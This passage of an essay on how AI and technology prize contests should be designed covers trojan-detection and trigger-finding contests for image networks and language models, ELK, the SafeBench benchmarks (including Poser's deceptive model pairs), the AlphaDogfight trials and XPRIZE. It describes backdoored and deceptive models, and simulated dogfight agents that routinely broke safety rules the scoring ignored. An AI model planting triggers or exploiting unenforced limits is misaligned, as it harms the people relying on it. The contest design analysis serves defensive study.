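GoUp built its houses with hard-coded sequences for pillars, walls and doors. It scored 1.11 on the house-building task, and no other team scored above 0.04. KAIROS, which had won the year before with hand-written routines, followed the organisers' intentions this time and came ninth of the 11 ranked teams. One of the contest's advisers gave KAIROS a $1,000 research prize, while GoUp won $7,000. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* had also advertised $100,000 for especially surprising results, but Milani and colleagues list no award from that money.

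GoUp did nothing wrong, and its approach would suit a sponsor who only wanted those four tasks done. But the organisers wanted methods that would work on tasks nobody had scripted. Organisers could ban scripts, but Milani and colleagues point out that they would then have to check every entry and keep explaining what counts as a script.

A sponsor could instead announce new tasks after entries close and have contractors train each entry on them. A script for building a village house would then be little help in building a bridge. BASALT's organisers already had most of what this requires, because they retrained the finalists' agents to catch cheating, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback. The sponsor should score how well the agent does after training, because scoring the improvement would reward teams for starting with a bad agent.

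The same arrangement could directly test how well an agent can be corrected. Contractors could try to train an agent out of a bad habit, such as trampling crops, and the sponsor could measure how many hours this took and whether the habit returned in a different village.

### What the judges could see

Judges called about 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021, and 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from a few contractors to a larger pool of online workers, who had to pass a test on Minecraft and explain each choice. The explanations helped the organisers discard 417 poor answers, which left 3,049 from 65 workers.

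Better judges can still reward the wrong thing. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues accepted that entrants would aim for whatever the judges rewarded, even if the judges overlooked something important. This approach may be tolerable in a game, but in a safety contest it would favour systems that only look careful. A sponsor could have experts recheck a random sample of the comparisons using full logs, and publish how often the experts disagree with the judges.

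### Trojans in image networks

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network. The network works normally until it receives a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives whatever answer the attacker chose. Organisers who plant trojans themselves know which networks contain them, so they can score detectors automatically.

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, describe a 2022 contest in which 70 teams submitted entries. The organisers trained 8,000 image networks, some clean and some with trojans. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one (50% for guessing).

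| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a network has a trojan | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the answer the trigger produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger in the image | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |

The detection winner, Exness, calculated simple statistics from the numbers in each layer of a network and trained a simple predictor on them, without having to work out what the trojan did. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also uses a simple classifier on a network's weights.

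Mazeika and colleagues call this good news for defenders, because it suggests that planting a trojan leaves a large mark on a network. That may be right, but the entrants had labelled examples made by the same planting methods as the test networks, which a real attacker would not provide. The result is strong evidence that detectors can recognise familiar planting methods, but weaker evidence that they can recognise unfamiliar ones.

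The organisers also overlooked a flaw in another part of the contest, where teams built trojaned networks to fool existing detectors. A team's score was the highest AUROC that any of three detectors achieved, and lower was better. But a detector with an AUROC of 20% is as useful as one with 80%, because a defender can reverse its verdicts. Teams therefore had a reason to push some detectors below 50%, which made their trojans easier to find. The organisers could have removed this incentive by counting an AUROC of 20% as 80%.

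In the final round, entrants tried to detect trojans made with one of the best evasion methods. Existing detectors scored at most 60.3%, but two teams scored 100%. Evading existing detectors is therefore poor evidence that a trojan will evade future ones.

Half of the networks in the detection test had trojans, far more than a buyer would expect. If one model in 10,000 on a download site has a trojan, a detector that catches 99% of trojans but wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag about 100 clean models for every trojaned one. AUROC doesn't show this, so a sponsor should also publish how many trojans each detector catches at a false alarm rate low enough for a real user to investigate the alarms.

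### Triggers in a language model

The 2023 contest moved to language models. The organisers trained a model to produce 100 harmful texts, each in response to ten planted triggers. They gave entrants all the texts but revealed the triggers for only 20 of them. Entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80.

The score was the average of two measures. One was how closely the model's output matched the harmful text when given an entrant's trigger. The other, called recall, was how closely the entrant's guesses matched the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team scored 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167 on recall, for an average of 0.577. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 on recall, because some of their words would match by chance.

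The winner could make the model produce the harmful texts almost every time, but its guesses were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were. Many other strings produce the same text, and some work better than the planted trigger. These strings are real weaknesses, but an ordinary model may have similar ones, so finding them doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. A sponsor could also run each team's search on a clean copy of the model. If the search succeeds there just as easily, its success isn't evidence of a trojan.

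Maloyan and colleagues add that a real defender may not know which harmful texts to look for and may have no clean copy of the model to compare against. They note that cryptographic methods can hide a trojan so well that finding it is provably infeasible, although researchers have shown this only for toy models.

### Scoring what people can work out

Another contest with planted trojans came closer to measuring oversight. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes two challenges for tools that show people what an image network responds to. In the first, entrants had to beat nine existing methods at helping people recruited online recognise the triggers of 12 known trojans. In the second, entrants could use any method to identify four secret triggers, which were everyday things such as a spoon.

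Under the first challenge's rule, a tool that locates a trigger but displays it unrecognizably scores low, which is sensible for a tool meant for human use. A sponsor who copies this design should also test a group of people without the tool, because they may guess some triggers anyway. The sponsor should include networks without trojans too, because people who know there is a trojan may keep looking until they think they see one.

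### Planted faults and natural ones

Organisers know where the planted faults are, but those faults may not resemble the ones that arise by accident. Accidental faults are the ones users have to worry about, but nobody has a complete list of them, so a sponsor can count the faults entrants find but not the ones they miss.

Software testers have long planted faults in programs to estimate the number of natural ones. If a tool finds 80% of the planted faults and 8 natural ones, they assume it has also found 80% of the natural faults, and estimate that there are 10. This estimate depends on both kinds being equally easy to find. If the tool actually finds only 20% of natural faults, there are 40.

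The AI Cyber Challenge shows how misleading this estimate could be. Its entrants found 86% of the planted flaws and, by one count, 25 natural ones, which would imply about 29 natural flaws in total, with only 4 left to find. But the programs they searched had already been used and repaired for years, so the remaining natural flaws were probably harder to find than the planted ones.

A sponsor can also estimate the total number of faults without planting any, by having two teams search separately. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and they have 10 in common, the second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. Together the teams found 25, which leaves about 5. But teams that use similar methods tend to find the same easy faults, so the real number is likely to be higher.

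TrojAI is a US government programme that has run trojan-detection contests since 2019. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the programme's evaluators ran separate experiments after the contests to test how over-specialised the detectors were and how well they worked on natural trojans, which are triggers that nobody planted. Other sponsors could budget for both experiments from the start and tell entrants that performance on natural trojans will affect the prize.

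For faults without an answer key, sponsors can also rely on expert judges, as OpenAI did in its contest on gpt-oss-20b. Judging takes a lot of reading, since the contest drew more than 600 submissions, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize scored natural faults in a way that left little room for dispute. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, and the organisers wanted tasks where they don't. Each entrant submitted a set of questions with correct answers, a plot of how models of different sizes performed on them, and an argument that the task mattered. Anyone could check the plot by running the models, so the judges needed discretion mainly to assess the task's importance.

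*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' paper, lists a possible grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The contest had two rounds, and first-round entrants got reviewers' comments and results on more models, then could improve their tasks and enter again. This is an easy way to improve the evidence, because a team can fix a badly worded question before the final decision.

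The prize's entrants correctly described the models they tested, but some of the patterns they found did not continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested 11 of the prize's tasks on larger models. On six, performance fell as models grew and then rose again. When the prompt included one worked example, none of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline.

The underlying question was still useful in 2025, when *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* built on the contest's tasks and presented new ones on which models do worse when they reason for longer. A sponsor who wants durable findings could pay half of each prize at once and the rest if the result still holds on models released a year later.

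### Ideas for getting honest answers

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, paid for ideas about a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. The aim is to train an AI system to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer and people can't check it.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains the problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through cameras, and the AI learns by trial and error which answers they reward. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. An AI that has learned to say what people would believe will answer that the diamond is safe, but during training it may have given the same answers as an honest one.

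The judges used a worst-case standard, under which one good counterexample is enough to reject a method without building anything. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that for every training method its researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the AI would give a clearly wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly. They acknowledged that such cases might never arise in practice. A counterexample also doesn't show how often a method would fail, so a useful but imperfect method could look no better than a useless one.

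Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards to eight of those people. It adds that a member of the center's board would have won $15,000 but was ineligible. In total, the contest received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

The competition drew many partial ideas but no solution. The organisers promised to publish summaries of the proposals with their counterexamples, so later researchers could avoid repeating mistakes. The group then turned to how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise, a mathematical question it described as central to its approach. For a problem this open, many small prizes are probably better than one large prize that nobody can win. But a sponsor should describe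 the winning entries as promising ideas, because none of them is evidence that a particular system is honest.

### Paying for the tests themselves

SafeBench paid researchers to build safety benchmarks that others could use to test AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced the results in 2025. Nearly 100 entries competed for three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, a total of $250,000. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assesses safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy its measurements are to evaluate.

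One of the top winners, Cybench, contains 40 professional-level hacking tasks. By the time of the award, Anthropic and the US and British government AI safety institutes had used it to test advanced models. Another, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents can do useful work while resisting hidden malicious instructions. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*, it had attracted a lot of interest since its release in 2024. The prizes went partly to work that people were already using, which lowers the risk of choosing a useless benchmark but makes it harder to know whether the contest caused anyone to build a new one.

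The rules required entries to distinguish safety from general capability, which is difficult. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks largely follow a model's general ability, so a developer can raise a "safety" score just by training a more capable model. Judges could check for this by running each entry on a range of models and measuring how well the models' general ability predicts their scores. Cybench needs different treatment because it measures a dangerous ability, and a high score on it is a warning.

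The way benchmarks report results can also mislead. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 79% of the benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, which ignores how serious each failure is. It warns that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm the model causes. A sponsor could require entrants to grade failures by severity and give evidence that a better score means less harm.

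Planted faults could help judges test the benchmarks. Poser, one of the second-prize winners, contains 324 pairs of language models, each with one consistently well-behaved model and one trained to be deceptive. The task is to find the deceptive model by examining only the models' internals. Judges could secretly prepare similar pairs for each kind of harm that entrants claim to measure, with the two models matched in general ability. If a benchmark gives both models in a pair the same score, it has missed the planted fault.

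## Staging a contest in public: the air combat trials

In 2019, DARPA started a programme called Air Combat Evolution to raise fighter pilots' trust in AI. DARPA wanted AI to handle the split-second flying in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, while the pilot directed the wider battle. The programme began with a public contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another and the winner then fought a human pilot.

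DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) said the fights would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident that the AI could handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". The contest's champion won with head-on attacks that the air force forbids in training.

### Three trials and a broadcast

DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from small companies and a university research institute to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the event. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), by four of the laboratory's staff, reports that the teams' agents faced opponents written by the laboratory in the first two trials, in November 2019 and January 2020. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The most advanced had learned by fighting copies of itself.

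The pandemic moved the third trial online, where it ran for three days in August 2020. The organisers staged it like an e-sports final, with a commentary desk modelled on the American television programme *SportsCenter*. Viewers could see each aircraft's path, the zone where it could do damage, its remaining health and the agent's use of the controls. The broadcast drew more than 440,000 views on YouTube. According to *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020), the winner received no prize money, only bragging rights and the programme manager's old flight helmet.

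Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the final. Its agent then fought an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. The agent won all five rounds, and Banger never hit it.

### What the simulator rewarded

The simulator told each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft. The agents did not have to fire a gun either. An agent did damage whenever it kept its nose pointed within one degree of its opponent at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, give the damage per second as

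(3000 − *d*) / 2500

where *d* is the distance in feet. An agent therefore did damage five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500.

Air force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other, or to fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail (180 degrees is head-on). The simulator enforced neither rule. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, attacked head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The 500-foot rule matters in real combat too, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris.

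Lockheed Martin's agent was more cautious than Heron's. In the final it got 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet it tended to break off and seek a better position for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. When Lockheed Martin's agent survived the first pass, it could usually gain the advantage, but mostly it didn't survive, and Heron's agent won with only a little health left.

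The rules counted those narrow wins the same as wins without any damage. DARPA could instead have subtracted the damage an agent suffered from the damage it inflicted. An agent that destroyed its opponent but lost 90% of its own health would then score 10 points, while one that inflicted 60% damage and suffered 10% would score 50. Pilots would probably rather fly beside the second agent.

The simulator did enforce one safety limit. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost the round. In earlier trials, Heron's agent had done this in almost half of defensive situations, the agent's lead developer says in Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an account of the final. Heron's main goal for the third trial was to eliminate these failures. In the last round, Banger took the fight to low altitude to exploit the old weakness, but the agent stayed above the limit.

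| Training or contest limit | Cost of breaking it in the simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay above 1,000 feet | Loss of the round | Heron cut failures sharply |
| Stay 500 feet from the other aircraft | None | Agents broke it routinely |
| Take no shots beyond 135 degrees | None | Agents broke it routinely |

Lockheed Martin's finished agent learned to respect the altitude limit and lost none of 300 test fights by breaking it, although one of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day. The agents could probably also have learned to keep their distance if they had lost rounds for collisions and near misses.

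The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, the programme manager, as saying that the violations were "exactly what we want", because they let the air force explore tactics it would normally reject as too risky. That is a sensible aim for research, but it is hard to combine with an event meant to show pilots that AI behaves predictably and within limits.

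### What five wins could prove

DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020) quotes Javorsek saying the event was about increasing trust, whoever won. Afterwards he said he would count it a success if it had convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions. DeMay and colleagues list three questions the trials were meant to answer: whether AI could learn to dogfight, whether companies new to defence could contribute, and whether a contest could speed up development. They answer yes to all three. None of the questions concerns trust, and their account gives viewing figures and kill counts but no measurements of pilots' opinions before and after the event.

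Five wins are also a small sample. Even if the rounds were independent, an agent that loses 45% of its rounds would win five in a row about one time in twenty. All five rounds were against the same pilot. Lockheed Martin's agent, despite its different style, also beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0, which suggests that the conditions favoured AI agents in general.

Critics pointed to several of those conditions. C.W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot whose analysis The Aviationist summarises, noted that Banger followed a standard plan, manoeuvring for a shot from behind and passing up head-on shots, while the agent took them at once. Pilots don't normally practise dogfighting in simulators, which lack the noise, physical forces and field of view that pilots rely on. The Aviationist also argues that the agent might have lost with imperfect information or against two opponents.

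The rules helped Banger in one respect, because he could adapt during the event while the agents were not allowed to learn. He lasted longer in each round. Afterwards he said it would show "a lack of integrity" to deny that he trusted the AI's fine control and aim. He had good grounds for that trust, having faced both in the fights. But the fights gave him no evidence about whether the agent would hold its fire when a friendly aircraft crossed its path.

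Javorsek said, "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone." In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he calls modelling and simulation "doomed to succeed" and suggests the agent may have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact".

Lockheed Martin's engineers had already found that the same agent, given identical inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million between graphics processors. The agent acted 50 times a second, so the differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers retrained the agent with rounded numbers to make its behaviour more consistent. Nobody watching the broadcast could have spotted such a fault, but organisers can check for it by repeating every fight on a second type of computer, and can publish how many results change.

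DARPA officials gave viewers different impressions of how ready the technology was. David Honey, the acting deputy director, opened the competition by saying its tools were ready for weapons designers to use. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports Javorsek's estimate that even a perfect system would take about ten years to reach a combat jet. The two statements may be compatible, but a 5–0 score makes the first much easier to believe.

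### Experiments and displays

In July 1984, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at 100 miles per hour into a flask built to carry used nuclear fuel. Television cameras filmed the crash, the flask survived, and the board presented this as proof that its flasks were safe.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1988), in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*, argued that the crash was a display, not an experiment. People run an experiment to find something out, so the result is in doubt and experts may disagree about what it means. The organisers of a display are already confident of the result, and arrange the event so that the audience draws the intended conclusion. Greenpeace objected that the board had used a sturdier flask than some in service, and that a real crash could be worse. Viewers could see that this flask had survived this crash, but could not judge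 either objection.

A display can also go wrong. Later that year, American agencies crashed a remote-controlled airliner to demonstrate a fuel additive meant to prevent fires, but the aircraft burned. Experts then argued over whether it had hit the ground as planned and whether the test had been fair, questions that far fewer people would have asked if it hadn't burned.

The AlphaDogfight final was partly an experiment because the result was in some doubt; one commentator expected a very close fight. But the audience watched it as a display. A fighter pilot could recognise and discount a forbidden shot, while most viewers could see only whose health ran out first. Neither could see how the agent would behave under other conditions, which a pilot needs to know before trusting it.

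### Drawing what nobody can see

Air combat is easier to show to an audience than the Cyber Grand Challenge, which took place inside computers, so DARPA had to invent pictures for its live audience. In one view, ordinary requests travelled towards each machine as white spheres, which turned green if the machine handled them correctly and red if it dropped them. Attacks appeared as cones in the attacker's colour. Another view showed a running program as a thread from left to right, with loops where the code repeated. Each program also had its own geometric shape, and the more a machine altered the program, the more the shape changed.

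These pictures let people follow the action but not judge it. A small change in a program's shape could mean a neat repair or a hidden back door. The scoreboard compared the machines only with one another, so the audience could not tell that an idle machine would have come third.

The data DARPA released later revealed this, and did more for assurance than the graphics. A scoreboard line for an idle machine would have let the audience see it live. The organisers could have improved the AlphaDogfight display just as easily by adding a running count of passes inside 500 feet, since it already showed the distance between the aircraft.

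### From the simulator to a real F-16

DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the programme skipped a planned stage of flying small aircraft first, which saved a year or more. In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA reported no major problems, but the results differed somewhat from those in simulation.

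Several limits left out of the contest now became requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the agents had to keep the aircraft within its flight limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, obey combat training rules and have a clear line of fire. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the team also added rules against overloading the airframe, which were missing from the early simulations.

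In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. That distance is still 20 times that of Heron's closest passes in the simulator.

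The air force said that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that officials withheld the results for national security reasons. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over as programme manager, added that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the testing.

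DARPA publicised the score of its 2020 contest, which ignored important safety rules, but in 2024 it kept the score secret and publicised compliance with safety rules. The 2024 approach suits assurance better, but besides hearing that nobody pressed the switch, outsiders need to know how many fights took place, how close the agents came to each limit, and when a safety pilot was supposed to intervene. If the records must stay secret, a sponsor can show them to independent examiners with security clearance and publish their verdict on each limit.

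The programme had made 21 test flights by then. Even if no safety pilot had taken over on any of them, the true intervention rate could still be as high as one flight in seven by the rule of three. That calculation also assumes an unchanging system, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the test pilot school, acknowledged that there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

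### Measuring trust

The later programme tried to measure whether pilots trusted an AI to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. In January 2023, the test pilot school used simulators to study how well pilots and agents agreed, and DARPA planned follow-up flights in the X-62A.

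A pilot's pulse is far better evidence of trust than a count of YouTube views, but it can show only whether the pilot trusts the agent, not whether the agent deserves that trust. A pilot who is relaxed with a faulty agent is in more danger than one who is nervous. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) uses records from many test flights of a small autonomous aeroplane to trace how its staff's trust changed over time. Researchers could compare such a record with a log of the aircraft's faults to see whether trust fell when reliability did.

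### The X-62A in 2026

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the best demonstrations on the X-62A, which involved no dogfight. The software demonstrated keeps an aircraft within set limits on altitude, location and the forces of a turn. It continually calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would still keep the aircraft inside those limits. It leaves the pilot's commands unchanged while there is plenty of room, and blends in more of the backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears a limit.

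The team tested the software in 14 scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot who in some cases deliberately tried to break the limits. The software kept the aircraft within them every time. Fourteen successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 20%, but there is also a mathematical argument that the method works if the model of the aircraft is accurate. A viewer can easily understand the test, in which a skilled pilot tries to make the aircraft break a stated limit and the software has to prevent it. The next step would be to repeat the test with an AI agent trying to break the limits.

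The X-62A's agents are also starting to work without perfect information. In April 2026, an AI agent used a real infrared sensor to find a T-38 jet and steer into position to attack it. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had noted that the aircraft had no real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or contested conditions, a gap these flights begin to fill.

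Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) also reports 27 intercepts. The company supplied the AI, and one of its vice presidents described the performance as reliable. A reader can't judge that without knowing how many intercepts the agent attempted. If it succeeded 27 times out of 27, its failure rate is probably below 11%, but if it needed 40 attempts, it failed about a third of the time. In a parallel programme, the air force tested stricter rules to stop an agent exceeding limits set by its operators. The Aviationist gives no results for those rules, which matter more for trust than the intercepts do.

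### Staging a contest for sceptics

A sponsor that wants its audience to learn something should publish the test conditions well before the event. For a dogfight, these would include the number of rounds, the starting positions, the information each side receives and the safety limits. The sponsor should also say beforehand what result would lower its confidence, such as more than one pass inside 500 feet in 100 rounds, because otherwise it can explain away almost any failure.

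Sceptics should choose some of the cases. Lemoine might have picked a fight against two opponents, or a fight with noisy sensors. Greenpeace could have chosen a flask at random from those in service and decided how the train would hit it. The sponsor can require each case to be one the system is supposed to handle, and let a neutral judge settle disputes. The sponsor should report results from the sceptics' cases separately from those of ordinary cases.

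Broadcasters prefer exciting fights, so the organisers should choose some of the televised fights at random and also show the worst failures. When a finalist flies into the ground, the commentators could ask its builders to explain the cause, then replay the same situation with the repaired system. This would teach the audience more about the system than showing another quick kill.

Finally, the sponsor can test the broadcast. Before the event, it could secretly prepare a second agent with a serious fault, such as a tendency to ignore friendly aircraft. One group of pilots would watch the sound agent and another the faulty one, with the same format and commentary. Each pilot would say when they would hand over control to the agent they watched. If both groups are equally willing, the broadcast is raising trust without helping pilots tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

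## Setting the purse, the deadline and the judges: XPRIZE

XPRIZE is an American non-profit that designs challenge competitions and finds donors to fund them. Its first contest paid for a single witnessed feat. Later contests required evidence such as laboratory tests, independent cost calculations or a year of measurements. Whether entrants could afford this evidence depended largely on the purse, the deadline and how the judges worked.

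### A prize for one feat

The Ansari X Prize, announced in 1996, offered $10 million to the first team to fly a privately built three-person spaceship to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the winner was Burt Rutan's SpaceShipOne, funded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It made its second prize flight in October 2004.

Judges could check this result with tracking data and a calendar. Requiring two flights also ruled out a craft that needed rebuilding after each trip. But two successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%, and the rules did not require a smooth flight. The first prize flight counted even though the craft rolled repeatedly as it climbed. Ten years later SpaceShipTwo, a larger craft developed from it, broke up on a test flight and one of its two pilots died. The prize showed that a private team could reach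 space, as its sponsors wanted, but it did not show that the craft was safe for passengers.

*Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay, 2011) examines the Ansari prize, the DARPA vehicle races and a contest for rocket-powered landers. Kay distinguishes "first-to-achieve" prizes from "best-in-class" prizes, in which entrants typically meet at one event and the best of those above a minimum standard wins. The Ansari prize was first-to-achieve, which puts careful teams at a disadvantage because a rival may win the whole purse while they spend an extra month testing. When the event has a fixed date, a team can test until then without this risk.

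### What evidence does to the number of entrants

Suppose a sponsor offers $10 million to one winner, every team has an equal chance, and teams enter only for the money. If an entry costs $400,000 to build, up to 25 teams can enter before their average winnings fall below their costs. If the rules also require each team to spend $100,000 on testing, the number drops to 20. If they require $600,000 of testing, it drops to 10. The sponsor could instead pay for the $600,000 tests for five finalists only, which would cost it $3 million and leave room for all 25 teams.

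Real entrants are less calculating. Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Grand Innovation Prizes*, used direct observation, interviews and surveys to study the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, a $10 million contest for highly efficient cars. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the contest's 111 teams together spent far more than the purse, and that three of them each spent more than they could have won. Many entrants told the researchers that winning was not a significant motive and that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun.

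Even enthusiastic teams, however, may not be able to afford much testing. Bhushan, in *The incentives and disincentives of innovation prizes*, surveyed teams that had dropped out of the car contest. They had seen the prize as a chance to raise money for their projects, and they left because they couldn't raise enough. Campbell, in *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, found that 35% of the teams had not existed before the contest. Such teams are unlikely to own a test laboratory, so a testing requirement that is routine for a car manufacturer could shut them out.

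### Testing cars that people could buy

The car contest required more than high mileage. X PRIZE's *About the Challenge* promised "real cars, meeting real standards", and called for very low emissions and a design that a company could put into production. According to PBS's *The Automotive X Prize*, a winning vehicle had to complete all the track tests, achieve the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon, meet federal safety standards and undergo a dynamometer test, which measures a car's performance on rollers in a laboratory. Speed was used only to break ties.

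The organisers used testers who already had the equipment and a reputation to protect. Xconomy's *We Can Get There From Here* reports that Consumer Reports, a magazine that tests products for buyers, ran safety tests on the track, and that the US government's Argonne National Laboratory verified results indoors. A small team therefore didn't have to build a laboratory or persuade judges to trust its own figures.

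The organisers also raised the standard in stages. A team from a West Philadelphia high school reached the knockout round, where it needed only 67 miles per gallon to advance to the finals, but it fell short. Fewer than 30 teams were left by the final rounds in 2010, so the organisers could save the most expensive tests for them. Three teams shared the purse.

Safety standards are harder to apply to prototypes than mileage standards. A crash test destroys the car, and the high-school team had built only two. A sponsor could pay each finalist to build a spare body for crash testing. If the sponsor accepts a computer simulation instead, it should say that nobody has crash-tested the car.

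The organisers also changed the rules during the contest, splitting a single class of vehicle into two divisions and adding two races to the original one. Murray told MIT News that such changes are almost inevitable but must respect the teams already committed. Burstein and Murray (2016), in *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory*, use the same contest to argue that running a prize resembles an experimental form of regulation. In a contest that demands evidence, a late change can be expensive because teams may have to repeat tests they have already paid for. A sponsor could promise in the rules to reimburse teams for any test that a rule change makes obsolete.

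### An answer key less accurate than the standard

The Archon Genomics X Prize set a standard of accuracy that nobody yet knew how to check. Its original 2006 rules required a team to sequence 100 human genomes in ten days for no more than $10,000 each. Davies (2011), in *Archon Genomics X Prize Revamps Rules Prior to 2013 Kick Off*, reports that only eight organisations registered over the next few years. Some observers blamed the strict rules, especially the ten-day limit and the requirement for phasing (determining which of a person's two copies of a chromosome carries each genetic difference).

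In 2011, XPRIZE extended the time limit to 30 days, cut the permitted cost to $1,000 per genome and allowed at most one error per million bases (the letters of the genetic code). Each sequence also had to be 98% complete. The organisers hoped these requirements would define a "medical grade" genome. If no team met them all, the $10 million would go to the best teams in accuracy, completeness and phasing.

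Alzforum's *100 Centenarian Genomes in 30 Days Could Net $10 Million* quotes an organiser saying that no agreed measure existed for validating a sequencing technique. XPRIZE therefore had to create an answer key. bcbio's *Genomics X Prize public phase* (2012), written by a member of the group that built the scoring software, describes the method. The group took DNA from one man whose genome researchers had already studied and concentrated on about 4% of the genome, so that it could read each part many times. It used two sequencing technologies and three programs to find variants, the places where his DNA differs from a standard reference. The group kept the variants that several methods agreed on and used a trained classifier to decide doubtful cases.

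An entrant at the limit of one error per million bases would make about 130 errors in the 129.5 million bases the key covered. With a perfect key, that is enough to estimate an error rate well, provided the chosen regions are no easier than the rest of the genome. But the draft key contained 17,654 variants that appeared in neither of two other sequences of the same man's DNA. Some were probably real differences that the other methods had missed. If all of them were mistakes, the key would have had 136 errors per million bases, compared with the limit of one for entrants. The competing methods typically disagreed on 7% to 17% of the variants they reported.

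With that many doubtful entries in the key, judges can't distinguish a team that meets the standard from one that narrowly misses it. The organisers deserve credit for finding this out in public. They released the data and the scoring software, and Bio-IT World's *X Prize Launches Open Bioinformatics Challenge* (2012) describes a side contest for improvements to the method. But they had announced the standard ten months before releasing the draft key. A sponsor should set a numerical standard only after checking that its own measurements are several times more accurate than the standard requires.

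### Why the genome prize ended

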